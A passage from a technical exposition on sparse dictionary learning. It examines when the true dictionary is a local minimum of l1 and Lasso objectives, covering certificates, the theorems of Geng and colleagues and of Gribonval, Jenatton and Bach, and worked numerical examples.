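| Correction | Each of 10 samples of $a_2$ alone | Each of 15 samples of $a_1 + a_2$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All samples use $a_1$ | +1.73 | −0.58 | +8.7 |
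| All samples use $a_3$ | +0.58 | +0.58 | +14.4 |
| Each sample uses the cheaper one | +0.58 | −0.58 | −2.9 |

Without $a_3$ and its samples, the remaining 55 samples easily pass the two-atom test. The extra atom makes the true dictionary unstable because samples that use only $a_2$ can then be coded in the wrong dictionary with a smaller $\ell_1$ norm.

The full condition for the joint problem therefore gives every sample its own null-space vector $v_n$. Writing $z_k$ for row $k$ of the tilt as before, Gribonval and Schnass require

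$$\Big|\sum_k\langle u_k,z_k\rangle+\sum_n\langle v_n,\mathrm{sign}(x_n)\rangle\Big| \;<\; \sum_{(k,n):\,x_{kn}=0}\Big|\sum_{j\neq k}z_{kj}x_{jn}+v_{kn}\Big|$$

for every combination of tilts and null-space vectors that changes the codes. Setting all the $v_n$ to zero gives the ratio test, and setting the tilt to zero gives the condition for the true codes to be the cheapest. The example satisfies both of these but violates the full condition.

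The ratio test can still show that a dictionary is not a local minimum. With unlimited random data, $\rho_k$ has the same formula as for a basis, so the part of Wu and Yu's theorem that says when a dictionary fails also applies to the joint problem, as does the quick check on the largest inner product.

Passing the ratio test means much less when a dictionary has more atoms than dimensions, because the true codes may not have the smallest l1 norm. For example, the six diagonals of an icosahedron give six atoms in three dimensions, and every pair has an inner product of 0.447 or −0.447. With two active atoms per sample, the ratio test compares $\sqrt2 \times 0.447 = 0.63$ with a limit of 0.8, so the dictionary passes. Yet half of the samples have a code with a smaller l1 norm than the true one. If two atoms have a negative inner product, the true code for their sum has an l1 norm of 2, but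 the two atoms that lie between them can produce the same sum with a norm of 1.24.

### Certificates

Geng and colleagues gave the first proof that an overcomplete true dictionary can be a local minimum of the l1 objective. They consider all pairs of dictionaries with unit-length atoms and codes that together reproduce the data exactly. These pairs form a smooth curved surface, and the l1 norm of the codes is a function on it.

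Near the true pair, they replace the surface by its tangent space. If atom $k$ changes by $\delta_k$ and code $n$ by $\Delta x_n$, the tangent space contains the changes with

$$D_0\,\Delta x_n + \sum_k x_{kn}\,\delta_k = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \langle a_k,\delta_k\rangle = 0 .$$

The first equation preserves the sample, and the second preserves the length of the atom. Minimising the l1 norm over these changes is a convex problem. If making no change is its only solution, the true pair is a local minimum of the original problem. Conversely, if the true pair is a local minimum, making no change is one of the convex problem's solutions.

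To prove that no change lowers the norm, one can look for a certificate, which is a set of vectors that rules out every improvement at once. Here it consists of one vector $w_n$ with $d$ entries for each sample, satisfying two conditions:

- The inner product $\langle a_k, w_n\rangle$ equals the sign of $x_{kn}$ if atom $k$ is active in the sample, and lies between −1 and 1 if it is not.
- For each atom $k$, the sum $\sum_n x_{kn}w_n$ is a multiple of $a_k$.

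The first condition proves that each true code is the cheapest. For any other code $x'$ of the same sample, $\|x'\|_1 \geq \sum_k x'_k\langle a_k,w_n\rangle = \langle y_n,w_n\rangle = \|x_n\|_1$. The second condition deals with tilts. By the first condition, the l1 norm changes by at least $\sum_n\langle w_n, D_0\Delta x_n\rangle$. Substituting the tangent-space equation turns this into

$$-\sum_k\Big\langle\delta_k,\ \sum_n x_{kn}w_n\Big\rangle ,$$

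which is zero because each $\delta_k$ is perpendicular to $a_k$. To make the true pair a strict minimum, it is enough that the inner products with inactive atoms lie strictly between −1 and 1 and that every nonzero change makes some zero coefficient nonzero.

For a basis, the inner products with inactive atoms are the slopes from the earlier test, and one can choose each freely. With $K > d$, the $d$ entries of $w_n$ determine all $K$ inner products, so they cannot vary independently. In the three-atom example, the first condition forces the vectors for the 15 samples of $a_1 + a_2$ to lean towards $a_1$, each with a component of 0.58 perpendicular to $a_2$. To cancel these components, the vectors for the ten samples of $a_2$ alone would each need a component of 0.87 in the opposite direction. That component could be as large as 1.73 if $a_1$ and $a_2$ were the only atoms, but $a_3$ limits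 it to 0.58, so no certificate exists.

Both conditions are linear, so someone who knows the dictionary and the codes can search for a certificate by linear programming. For a basis, the search splits into a separate programme for each atom. With an overcomplete dictionary, the same $w_n$ has to work for all atoms, so the search is a single programme with $dN$ unknowns.

### Why the usual proof fails

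When the dictionary is known, proofs that l1 minimisation works often use the restricted isometry property. This property requires the linear map in the constraints to nearly preserve the length of every sparse vector, so any sparse change to a solution changes the constrained values by about the same amount.

The linearised dictionary problem has such changes. Let $\Pi$ be a permutation matrix that moves every atom to a new position. If the codes change by $\Pi X$ and the dictionary by $-D_0\Pi$, the two effects on the data cancel exactly. Each atom's change is minus another atom, which is nearly perpendicular to it in an incoherent dictionary, so the change also nearly satisfies the length constraint. Since $\Pi X$ has exactly as many nonzeros as the true codes, the constraints cannot preserve the length of all sparse changes. Geng and colleagues point out that the property fails even for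 an orthonormal basis, the easiest case for dictionary learning.

This does not make the true dictionary unstable. Most of the nonzeros of $\Pi X$ fall where the true codes have zeros, so moving in this direction raises the l1 norm. The restricted isometry property is a stronger condition than local stability requires.

A similar difficulty arises in matrix completion, the task of filling in the missing entries of a low-rank matrix. A matrix whose only nonzero entry is missing has low rank, but its observed entries are all zero, so they can't be used to recover it. David Gross developed the golfing scheme for such problems. It builds a certificate in stages, using fresh random data at each stage to reduce the remaining error, like a golfer who needs several strokes to reach the hole.

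Geng and colleagues adapt this idea by going through the samples in order. For each sample, they start with the shortest vector whose inner products with the active atoms equal the required signs. If $s\mu$ is below 1/8, this vector's inner products with the inactive atoms are at most 1/4 in absolute value. They then add a correction of length 1/4, perpendicular to the active atoms, in the direction that best reduces the accumulated error in the second condition. The correction leaves the inner products with the active atoms unchanged and keeps those with the inactive atoms below 1/2 in absolute value.

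Geng and colleagues also prove that any change to the dictionary makes zero coefficients nonzero by an amount at least proportional to the size of the change. Because the inner products with inactive atoms are at most 1/2 instead of 1, each new coefficient adds at least half its size to the l1 norm. This increase outweighs a small remaining error in the certificate, so the error does not have to reach zero.

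### The theorem and its assumptions

In the s-sparse Gaussian model, Geng and colleagues prove that there are constants $C_1$, $C_2$ and $C_3$ such that, if

$$s \leq \min\{C_1/\mu,\ C_2K\},$$

the true dictionary and codes are a local minimum, except with probability at most

$$C_3\,\|D_0\|^2\,\sqrt{\frac{K^3 s}{N}}\;\log N .$$

Here $\|D_0\|$ is the operator norm, the largest factor by which the dictionary stretches a coefficient vector. If it stays bounded, the failure probability tends to zero once the number of samples grows faster than $K^3s$, apart from logarithmic factors. For 100 atoms with five active, $K^3s$ is five million. A dictionary of evenly spread atoms with $K = 2d$ has $\|D_0\|^2 = 2$, but coherence alone guarantees only $\|D_0\|^2 \leq 1 + K\mu$. For 1,000 atoms with coherence 0.1, this bound is 101, which would raise the required number of samples by a factor of about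 10,000.

The theorem shows how the limits scale but is little use for checking a particular dictionary. One step of the proof requires $s/K + s\mu$ to be below about 0.0006. No dictionary with $K = 2d$ has coherence that low unless it has more than two million atoms. Yet for $s = 1$, the triangle inequality shows that the true dictionary is a global minimum whatever its size.

Geng and colleagues consider the Gaussian distribution a convenience and expect other symmetric distributions to work too. They describe zero mean and common variance as more essential to the analysis. The three main assumptions do different work:

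- **Zero mean.** With random signs, the products of one coefficient with the sign of another average to zero, which keeps the error in the certificate small. The positive coefficients that led to merged atoms violate this assumption.
- **Common variance.** This matters for the proof but not for the result. As with a basis, rescaling one atom's coefficients makes no difference, because the old certificate still works.
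- **Uniform supports.** Each atom appears in about $sN/K$ samples, and no two atoms occur together unusually often, which excludes parent-and-child features.

In a Bernoulli-Gaussian model, the true codes of a few samples could be so dense that other codes for those samples have a smaller l1 norm. Geng and colleagues saw no essential obstacle to extending their approach to that model, but did not do so.

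### Simulations

Geng and colleagues also tested whether a local l1 optimiser recovers the dictionary. They used three ratios of dimensions to atoms, $d/K = 1$, 0.8 and 0.6, and varied the number of atoms and the sparsity. They ran ten trials at each setting, with $5K\log K$ samples in each data set. A trial counted as a success if the relative error of the learned dictionary was below $10^{-5}$.

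At all three ratios, the optimiser succeeded only when the codes were sparse enough, and the transition to failure was fairly sharp. With 50 atoms, $5K\log K$ is about 1,000 samples, while $K^3$ alone is 125,000, so the theorem's sample requirement looks far too high.

The successes are good evidence that the true dictionary is a local minimum at those settings, since the optimiser ended there with very little error. The failures are harder to interpret, because an optimiser can miss the true dictionary even when it is a local minimum. The dictionaries were mildly overcomplete, with at most 1.67 atoms per dimension. Typical image dictionaries have four, as did the 256-feature data on which Plascencia's autoencoders failed.

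### Is the limit 1/μ or 1/μ²?

For a basis, coherence $\mu$ allows on the order of $\mu^{-2}$ active atoms, but the overcomplete theorem allows only on the order of $\mu^{-1}$. The Welch bound limits how low the coherence of an overcomplete dictionary can be. For 256 atoms in 64 dimensions, coherence is at least 0.108, so $1/\mu$ is at most about 9, while $1/\mu^2$ can be as high as 85, which is more than the number of dimensions.

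In the certificate, an inactive atom's inner product with $w_n$ combines its overlaps with the $s$ active atoms. The lower limit comes from the worst case, where these overlaps add up without canceling. Their total is then about $s\mu$, which stays below 1 only for $s$ up to about $1/\mu$. With random signs, the overlaps partly cancel and typically total about $\sqrt{s}\,\mu$, which would allow $s$ up to about $1/\mu^2$.

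For the joint problem, however, the worst case matters. One example is a four-dimensional dictionary made of the coordinate axes $e_1, \dots, e_4$ and four mutually perpendicular atoms with entries $\pm\tfrac12$, including $h_1 = (1,1,1,1)/2$ and $h_2 = (1,1,-1,-1)/2$. Its coherence is 1/2. Since $e_1 + e_2 = h_1 + h_2$, the sample $e_1 + e_2 - h_1$ equals $h_2$. Its true code has $\ell_1$ norm 3, but the code that uses only $h_2$ has norm 1. Other samples with the same active atoms and signs also have codes of smaller norm than the true one, and with unlimited data such samples eventually appear. The same construction works in dimensions 16, 64 and higher powers of four, always with $s = 1/\mu + 1$ active atoms. Coherence alone therefore cannot guarantee that the true dictionary is a joint local minimum when samples have more than about $1/\mu$ active atoms.

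In the dictionary-only problem, even if a few samples have codes with a smaller $\ell_1$ norm than their true codes, the other samples may still keep the true dictionary a local minimum. Geng and colleagues thought this likely even when the number of active atoms is far above $1/\mu$. Wu and Yu, who study the dictionary-only problem, conjecture that $\mu^{-2}$ is the optimal order for overcomplete dictionaries too. They expect a full answer to need new techniques, because the expected objective has no closed form when $K > d$.

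A result for another criterion supports the conjecture. In *Local Identification of Overcomplete Dictionaries* (2014), Schnass proved that a criterion based on how strongly the atoms respond to the data has a local optimum close to the true overcomplete dictionary. In the most favourable case, this holds with up to the order of $\mu^{-2}$ active atoms, even if some samples have sparser codes than the true ones. The conjecture, however, concerns exact rather than approximate recovery, and uses l1.

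The conjecture still appears to be open. *From Symmetry to Geometry* (2020), a survey by Zhang, Qu and Wright, describes the theory of overcomplete objectives as still developing. The positive result it highlights is for maximising an l4 norm with up to three atoms per dimension. Studies of noisy overcomplete data, such as *Local stability and robustness of sparse dictionary learning* (2012), use the Lasso objective, so they do not settle the exact-reconstruction question either.

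## Adding noise and a Lasso penalty: a minimum near the truth, not at it

The tests so far all require exact reconstruction, so they do not suit noisy samples $y = D_0x + \varepsilon$. Gribonval and Schnass acknowledged that their criterion does not account for noise and called it a "good warm up tool". The Lasso objective tolerates noise, but the true dictionary is usually not a local minimum of it, even when the data are noiseless and pass the equality-constrained test. Under suitable conditions, the objective has a local minimum close to the true dictionary, at a distance proportional to $\lambda$.

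### Why the minimum moves

For a sample equal to $a_1$, tilting that atom by a small angle $t$ raises the objective in proportion to $t$ if reconstruction must be exact. This is the corner from the first-order test. The Lasso allows a reconstruction error of length about $t$, which adds only $t^2/2$ to the objective. Removing that error would add about $\lambda t$, so leaving it gives a lower objective for any tilt well below $\lambda$. The corner therefore becomes a smooth bowl whose width is of order $\lambda$.

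For samples with several active atoms, some tilt usually lowers the l1 norm of their codes. The penalty multiplies this reduction by $\lambda$, so the objective has a slope of order $\lambda$ at the true dictionary. Any nonzero slope moves the minimum of a smooth function, whereas a minimum at a corner stays in place if the slope is small enough. If the slope is $-\lambda g$ and the error term adds $ht^2/2$, the minimum is at $t = \lambda g/h$.

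The same balance determined how far the child's atom moved towards the parent's under the Lasso. With random signs, overlapping atoms move apart instead.

### The cost when the signs are known

An absolute value is awkward to minimise because its slope depends on the sign. If we know which atoms are active and with which signs, the l1 norm becomes an ordinary linear function and the Lasso code has a closed form. Let $J$ be the set of active atoms, $D_J$ the matrix of those atoms and $\sigma_J$ the vector of their signs. Setting the derivative to zero gives

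$$\hat x_J = (D_J^\top D_J)^{-1}\big(D_J^\top y - \lambda\sigma_J\big), \qquad \hat x_k = 0 \text{ for the other atoms.}$$

With $\lambda = 0$, the formula would give the least-squares fit. The $\lambda$ term usually shrinks the coefficients by an amount that depends on how the active atoms overlap. The formula gives the true Lasso code if the computed coefficients have the assumed signs and every inactive atom's inner product with the reconstruction error $y - D\hat x$ is below $\lambda$ in absolute value.

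Gribonval and colleagues insert this code into the objective, using the signs of the true coefficients, and average over random samples. They assume that, for any given set of active atoms, different coefficients are uncorrelated, as are their signs, and that the noise has equal variance in every direction and is uncorrelated with both. The expected cost of a dictionary $D$ minus that of $D_0$ is then

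$$\begin{aligned}\Delta(D) ={}& \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}[x^2]\;\mathbb{E}_J\,\|(I-P_J)D_{0,J}\|_F^2 \\ &+ \lambda\,\mathbb{E}|x|\;\mathbb{E}_J\big[\mathrm{Tr}(D_J^{+}D_{0,J}) - |J|\big] \\ &+ \tfrac12\lambda^2\;\mathbb{E}_J\,\mathrm{Tr}(H_{0,J}-H_J).\end{aligned}$$

Here $\mathbb{E}[x^2]$ and $\mathbb{E}|x|$ are the mean square and mean absolute value of a nonzero coefficient, and $\mathbb{E}_J$ is the average over the sets $J$ of active atoms. The matrix $P_J$ projects onto the span of $D_J$, $D_J^+$ computes the least-squares code, and $H_J = (D_J^\top D_J)^{-1}$.

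The first term is the part of the true atoms that the tilted atoms cannot reproduce. It is never negative and grows with the square of the tilt. The second term is the change in the l1 norm of the least-squares codes, and it can fall in proportion to the tilt. The third corrects for the shrinkage of the codes and is small when $\lambda$ is small.

The noise does not appear in this formula. A code with $s$ active atoms can absorb the noise in $s$ dimensions, and when the noise is equally strong in all directions, it doesn't matter which $s$ dimensions. Noise affects the position of the minimum indirectly, by requiring a larger $\lambda$.

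### Two atoms 60 degrees apart

Suppose two atoms in the plane are 60 degrees apart, so $\mu = 0.5$. Each atom occurs alone with probability $q$, and both occur together, with random signs, with probability $q/2$. All nonzero coefficients have size 1, there is no noise, and $\lambda = 0.1$.

These data pass the equality-constrained test. With random signs, the left side of the two-atom inequality is the inner product times the average use of an atom, $0.5 \times 1.5q = 0.75q$, which is less than the right side, $q$. The true dictionary is therefore a sharp local minimum when reconstruction must be exact.

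Now move each atom outward by an angle $t$, which widens the angle between them to $60^\circ + 2t$. The samples $a_1 - a_2$ benefit, since the l1 norm of their codes falls by about $3.46t$. The samples $a_1 + a_2$ lose, but only by about $1.15t$. On average the norm falls by $1.15t$, so the joint samples save $0.577\lambda q t$. The samples with a single atom pay $qt^2$ in reconstruction error. The sum is lowest at

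$$t \approx \lambda\cdot\tfrac12\cot 60^\circ = 0.029 \text{ radians} = 1.65^\circ .$$

The factor of one half is the probability of a joint sample divided by the probability that a given atom occurs alone.

This is only the leading term for small $\lambda$. The full three-term formula gives

$$\frac{\Delta}{q} = \sin^2 t \;-\; 2\lambda(1-\cos t) \;+\; \lambda\left(\frac{\sin(60^\circ+t)}{\sin(60^\circ+2t)}-1\right) \;+\; \frac{\lambda^2}{2}\left(\frac{1}{\sin^2 60^\circ}-\frac{1}{\sin^2(60^\circ+2t)}\right),$$

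which is lowest at $t = 1.15^\circ$. The table splits the change in cost into its three parts, in units of $0.001q$.

| Outward tilt of each atom | Reconstruction error | l1 norm | Shrinkage correction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.15° | +0.40 | −1.11 | +0.29 | −0.42 |
| 2.29° | +1.60 | −2.14 | +0.54 | 0.00 |
| 3.44° | +3.60 | −3.10 | +0.75 | +1.25 |

The formula holds only if the assumed signs are correct, so we check them at the minimum. A sample $a_1$ gets a coefficient of 0.90 on the first atom. The second atom stays inactive because its inner product with the remaining error is 0.064, below the limit of 0.1. The sample $a_1 + a_2$ gets two coefficients of 0.94, and $a_1 - a_2$ gets coefficients of 0.78 and −0.78. All the signs are correct, and they remain so for outward tilts up to about 3.8 degrees, which covers the whole table.

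The leading term becomes more accurate as $\lambda$ falls:

| $\lambda$ | Leading term | Actual shift of each atom |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.65° | 1.15° |
| 0.05 | 0.83° | 0.69° |
| 0.01 | 0.17° | 0.16° |

In a larger dictionary, any two atoms are active together less often, so the shift is smaller. If a dictionary has 101 atoms, five of them active in each sample, and all pairs are orthogonal except one pair 60 degrees apart, each atom in that pair shares only 4% of its samples with the other. The leading term is then $\lambda \times (0.04/0.96) \times \cot 60^\circ$, or about 0.14 degrees at $\lambda = 0.1$. If the coefficients vary in size, the leading term has an additional factor of $\mathbb{E}|x|/\mathbb{E}[x^2]$, so larger coefficients reduce the shift.

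### The equality test still matters

The Lasso objective has a minimum near the true dictionary only if the inactive atoms stay inactive. In the two-atom example, the inactive atom's inner product with the error approaches $0.75\lambda$ as $\lambda$ goes to zero, and the ratio in the equality-constrained test is also 0.75. If joint samples were as common as samples of each atom alone, the test ratio would be 1 and the inner product would reach $\lambda$. Beyond that point, the inactive atom becomes active and no longer keeps the other one in place, so the atoms move by an amount that does not vanish with $\lambda$.

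The two numbers agree because the reconstruction errors at a Lasso minimum, divided by $\lambda$, form a certificate of the kind Geng and colleagues used for overcomplete dictionaries, with the learned dictionary and its codes in place of the true ones. The scaled errors satisfy the condition on the inner products because the codes are optimal, and the condition on the weighted sums because the atoms are optimal.

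In the noiseless case we can let $\lambda$ shrink to zero. Gribonval and colleagues show that under their conditions there is then a local minimum arbitrarily close to $D_0$, and they conclude that $D_0$ is itself a local minimum of the equality-constrained objective. The region their theorem controls shrinks along with $\lambda$, so this conclusion needs another step, which uses the certificates. As the learned dictionary approaches $D_0$, the rescaled errors approach a certificate for $D_0$. The bounds from Gribonval and colleagues also keep the inner products with inactive atoms well below 1, as a strict minimum requires.

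This suggests reducing $\lambda$ during training to remove the shift. *Stable and Interpretable Unrolled Dictionary Learning* (2021) studies a neural network in which each layer performs one step of a Lasso solver. With the same $\lambda$ in every layer, the learned dictionary is guaranteed to converge only to a neighbourhood of the true one, whose size depends on $\lambda$. If $\lambda$ decreases from layer to layer, the bias in the gradient vanishes and the dictionary error shrinks at every update. In the paper's experiments, updating the dictionary with the gradient of the squared error alone also recovered the true atoms better than using the gradient of the full Lasso objective.

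A first-order condition also exists for Lasso minima when no true dictionary is known. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, considers non-negative codes and adds a constant offset to the reconstruction. His objective is otherwise twice the Lasso objective, so $\lambda$ has the same meaning. For each atom $k$, he takes the codes of the samples in which it is off, subtracts each coefficient's mean and divides by the distance from that mean to the coefficient's lowest value. At a local minimum, the convex hull of these rescaled codes must contain the negated vector of cosines between atom $k$ and the other atoms. The condition depends on $\lambda$ only through the codes. It implies, for example, that two atoms cannot point in nearly the same direction if at least one of them is active in every sample. Dorrell trained two-atom dictionaries at various angles and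 found the features stable only when the condition held.

### The theorem of Gribonval, Jenatton and Bach

The two-atom calculation covers only a single tilt. A general theorem has to cover every tilt of every atom at once, and allow for overcomplete dictionaries and noise. Gribonval and colleagues prove such a theorem for unlimited data.

In their model, each sample has $s$ active atoms, chosen uniformly at random. Besides uncorrelated coefficients and signs, they assume that every nonzero coefficient is at least $x_{\min}$ in absolute value, every code has Euclidean length at most $M_x$, and the noise vector has length at most $M_\varepsilon$. The coefficients do not have to be independent, but the lower bound excludes Gaussian coefficients, so neither of the two standard random models satisfies the assumptions. About 8% of standard normal coefficients are smaller than 0.1 in absolute value,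 and a Lasso with $\lambda = 0.1$ would set many of those to zero.

The cumulative coherence $\mu_s$ is here the l1 version: the largest sum of absolute inner products between one atom and any $s$ others. $\|D_0\|$ is the operator norm, and $M = D_0^\top D_0$ is the matrix of inner products. The theorem requires:

- **Coherence:** $\mu_s \leq \tfrac14$.
- **Sparsity:** $s \leq \dfrac{K}{16(\|D_0\|+1)^2}$.
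- **Coefficients:** $\dfrac{\mathbb{E}[x^2]}{M_x\,\mathbb{E}|x|} > 84\,(\|D_0\|+1)\,\dfrac{(s/K)\,\|M-I\|_F}{1-2\mu_s}$.
- **Penalty:** $\lambda \leq x_{\min}/4$.

Two constants then determine how close the minimum is. Write $\bar\lambda = \lambda/\mathbb{E}|x|$ for the penalty relative to the average coefficient, and $\kappa = \mathbb{E}|x|/\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[x^2]}$, which equals 1 when all nonzero coefficients have the same size and is smaller otherwise. The constants are

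$$C_{\min} = 24\,\kappa^2(\|D_0\|+1)\,\frac{s}{K}\,\|M-I\|_F, \qquad C_{\max} = \frac27\cdot\frac{\mathbb{E}|x|}{M_x}\,(1-2\mu_s).$$

The condition on the coefficients is the inequality $C_{\min} < C_{\max}$ written out. The last requirement limits the noise:

$$\frac{M_\varepsilon}{M_x} < \frac72\,(C_{\max}-C_{\min})\,\bar\lambda .$$

Under these conditions, take any radius $r$ with

$$C_{\min}\bar\lambda < r < C_{\max}\bar\lambda \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{M_\varepsilon}{M_x} < \frac72\,(C_{\max}\bar\lambda - r).$$

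The expected Lasso objective then has a local minimum at a distance less than $r$ from $D_0$. The distance is the Frobenius norm of the difference between the two dictionaries, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their entries.

The smallest radius the theorem guarantees is just above $C_{\min}\bar\lambda$. Like the shift in the two-atom example, it is proportional to $\lambda$ and vanishes when the atoms are orthogonal. It is an upper bound on the shift, and the theorem gives no lower bound.

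### Why a small sphere is enough

Locating the minimum exactly would be difficult, so the proof shows only that there is one within distance $r$ of $D_0$. Suppose that, among dictionaries with unit-length atoms, the expected cost is higher at every point at distance exactly $r$ from $D_0$ than at $D_0$ itself. The cost is continuous, so it has a lowest value somewhere in the closed ball of radius $r$ around $D_0$. That lowest point cannot be on the boundary, because $D_0$ has a lower cost, so it is inside the ball and is a local minimum of the original problem.

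The table for the two-atom example illustrates this along one direction. At a tilt of 1.15 degrees the objective is lower than at the true dictionary, so a sphere that small would not work. By 3.44 degrees it is higher than at the true dictionary.

To prove that the sphere is high enough, Gribonval and colleagues first bound the three-term formula. When $r$ is at most 0.15 and $\bar\lambda$ at most 1/4,

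$$\Delta(D) \;\geq\; \frac{\mathbb{E}[x^2]}{8}\cdot\frac{s}{K}\; r\,\big(r - C_{\min}\bar\lambda\big)$$

for every $D$ on the sphere, so the cost is higher as soon as $r$ exceeds $C_{\min}\bar\lambda$. The sparsity condition enters here. If a large share of the atoms is active in each sample, they can reproduce much of the error that a tilt causes, and reconstruction error no longer resists the tilt.

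The second step shows that the three-term formula gives the Lasso cost on the sphere, which requires the Lasso to find the correct signs with the tilted dictionary. Coding a sample with its true coefficients but the wrong atoms leaves an error of at most $rM_x + M_\varepsilon$. The Lasso finds the correct signs if this error is less than $\lambda(1-2\mu_s)$, with $\mu_s$ computed for the tilted dictionary, and every nonzero coefficient has magnitude at least $2\lambda$. This bounds $r$ by a multiple of $\lambda$ and leads to $C_{\max}$. The sphere must therefore be large enough for reconstruction error to outweigh the reduction in the l1 norm, but small enough to preserve the signs. Both limits are proportional to $\lambda$, so a smaller penalty does not make the condition on the coefficients easier to meet.

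### The range of penalties that noise allows

Substituting the definition of $C_{\max}$ into the noise requirement gives a window for the penalty:

$$\frac{M_\varepsilon}{(1-2\mu_s)(1-C_{\min}/C_{\max})} \;<\; \lambda \;\leq\; \frac{x_{\min}}{4}.$$

The Lasso activates extra atoms to fit the noise if $\lambda$ is too small, and may remove atoms that belong in the code if $\lambda$ is too large. The window for $\lambda$ is empty unless the length of the noise vector is less than a quarter of the smallest nonzero coefficient, and it narrows as the atoms overlap more.

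This requirement is strict because $M_\varepsilon$ bounds the length of the whole noise vector. In 64 dimensions, noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 per coordinate has a length of about 0.08. Even with orthogonal atoms, $\lambda$ must then exceed 0.08 and the smallest coefficient must exceed 0.32, which is 32 times the standard deviation per coordinate. Yet noise can activate an inactive atom only through their inner product, which is typically about 0.01.

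The lower limit on $\lambda$ also limits how close the guaranteed minimum can be. When $C_{\min}$ is much smaller than $C_{\max}$, the best radius is of the order of

$$\frac{M_\varepsilon}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[x^2]}}\;\kappa\,\|D_0\|\,\frac{(s/K)\,\|M-I\|_F}{1-2\mu_s}.$$

Extra data cannot improve this bound, because it already assumes unlimited data. Finite samples and outliers add errors of their own.

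### Why orthogonal dictionaries do not shift

An atom of fixed length can move only at right angles to itself, to first order. If $e_k$ is the small movement of atom $k$, the l1 term of the three-term formula changes by

$$-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}|x|\;\mathbb{E}_J\sum_{j,k\in J}(H_{0,J})_{jk}\,\langle a_j, e_k\rangle .$$

When the atoms are orthonormal, $H_{0,J}$ is the identity matrix and only the terms $\langle a_k, e_k\rangle$ remain, which are all zero. The shrinkage correction has no slope for the same reason. This leaves only the quadratic reconstruction error, which is lowest at the true dictionary.

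The theorem gives the same result, because $\|M-I\|_F = 0$ makes $C_{\min}$ zero. Gribonval and colleagues conclude that the expected objective has a local minimum exactly at $D_0$, even with noise and a fixed penalty, when $s \leq K/64$ and $M_\varepsilon < \lambda \leq x_{\min}/4$. This corrects their first draft, *Local stability and robustness of sparse dictionary learning*, which stated that a minimum of the regularised objective "cannot appear exactly at" the true dictionary. The draft's separate theorem for orthogonal dictionaries had an error radius proportional to the noise level, however many samples were available.

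Orthogonality prevents the shift only when coefficients and signs are uncorrelated. The parent and child atoms were also orthogonal, but the child atom moved because both atoms' coefficients were always positive.

The shift also vanishes when every sample has one active atom, since the sum then contains only terms with $j = k$. The theorem misses this case because its proof replaces the factor $(s-1)/(K-1)$, which is zero for $s = 1$, with the larger but simpler $s/K$.

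Some overcomplete dictionaries do not shift either. One example is the four-dimensional dictionary made of the coordinate axes and the four atoms with entries $\pm\tfrac12$. Flipping the signs of the third and fourth coordinates leaves $e_1$ in place and only reorders the other atoms or flips their signs. If supports are uniform, signs are random and the noise is the same in all directions, this flip does not change the distribution of the data. The slope at $e_1$ must therefore also stay the same, so it has no component along the third or fourth axis. Flipping the second and fourth coordinates rules out the second axis in the same way. The slope is therefore zero, even though $C_{\min}$ is not.

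The same argument works for larger dictionaries of this type, called Hadamard–Dirac dictionaries, and may explain a result in the draft *Local stability and robustness of sparse dictionary learning*. Its simulations used such a dictionary, with little noise and a growing number of samples. The draft's theory included an error due to coherence that more data could not remove, so the learning curve should eventually have levelled off. It did not, and the draft concluded that the dependence on coherence is much milder in practice. But symmetry removes the shift for this dictionary, so the experiment could not have measured how coherence affects less symmetric dictionaries.

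### How demanding the constants are

The scaling of the theorem's limits looks reasonable. For a dictionary made of two maximally incoherent orthonormal bases, $K = 2d$, $\mu = 1/\sqrt d$ and $\|D_0\| = \sqrt2$. With suitable coefficients, the number of active atoms can then grow in proportion to $\sqrt d$.

The factor of 84 changes the picture. The left side of the condition on the coefficients is never above 1. It approaches 1 only when nearly all of a code's energy is in a single coefficient, in which case the samples are effectively much sparser than $s$ suggests. Even then, bounding $\|M-I\|_F$ by $K\mu$, as Gribonval and colleagues do, turns the condition into

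$$\frac{203\,s\mu}{1-2s\mu} < 1, \qquad\text{or}\qquad d > 42{,}000\,s^2 \text{ approximately.}$$

For this dictionary, $\|M-I\|_F$ is exactly $\sqrt{2d}$, which lowers the requirement to about $21{,}000\,s^2$. With five active atoms, that is still more than 500,000 dimensions.

With independent coefficients, the left side of the condition is at most $1/\sqrt s$, so the required dimension grows with $s^3$ instead of $s^2$. For five active atoms with coefficients of $\pm1$, the condition requires about 2.6 million dimensions even with the exact norm.

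The same condition limits how overcomplete a dictionary can be. Lower bounds on $\|D_0\|$ and $\|M-I\|_F$ imply that

$$K - d < \frac{d^2}{7056\,s^2}.$$

Gribonval and colleagues describe this limit as $K \lesssim d^2$ and say it covers practical cases such as 256 atoms for 8-by-8-pixel image patches, since 256 is far below $64^2 = 4096$. With the constants included, the theorem does not cover that case. For $d = 64$, the right side of the limit is at most 0.58, so it allows no extra atoms. At 256 atoms and $s = 1$, the right side of the condition on the coefficients is at least 27, but the left side cannot exceed 1.

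The two-atom example is also far from meeting the theorem's conditions. Its coherence is 0.5, while the theorem allows at most 0.25, and the sparsity condition alone requires at least 64 atoms for every active one. The Lasso objective nevertheless has a minimum only 1.15 degrees from each true atom, so a dictionary that violates the conditions may still have a minimum close to the truth. In practice, computing the slope and the sign checks for a given dictionary is more informative than checking the theorem's conditions.

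### Which limits come from the proof

Gribonval and colleagues say several of the restrictions come from their method of proof. They think the limit $K \lesssim d^2$ is probably an artefact of using coherence. They also consider the lower bound on every nonzero coefficient stricter than necessary, and expect that a better proof could replace $x_{\min}$ in the condition on $\lambda$ with the average coefficient size. Averages could also replace the worst-case lengths $M_x$ and $M_\varepsilon$.

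Most of these restrictions come from the second step of the proof, which requires correct signs in every sample. If a few samples have the wrong signs, the formula is slightly inaccurate for them, but the average objective may barely change. An argument that allowed a few wrong signs could replace the coherence condition with a weaker one, that any $s$ atoms are far from linearly dependent, which may permit many more active atoms.

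It would also cover a larger neighbourhood. The lower bound on the three-term formula holds up to a distance of 0.15, whatever the penalty, but the requirement of correct signs restricts the theorem to distances of order $\lambda$. Extending the comparison to the larger ball would show that the nearby minimum has the lowest cost in a region whose size does not depend on $\lambda$. In general, that region could not be much larger, because swapping two atoms gives an equivalent dictionary with the same cost at a distance of order 1 or less.

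## How many samples are needed and how many outliers are tolerated

Most of the limits so far apply to the expected cost, which is an average over unlimited data. The cost on a real data set fluctuates around that average. A sample-size guarantee gives a number of samples that is enough to make it nearly certain that the conclusion about whether the true dictionary is a local minimum will be the same as for unlimited data.

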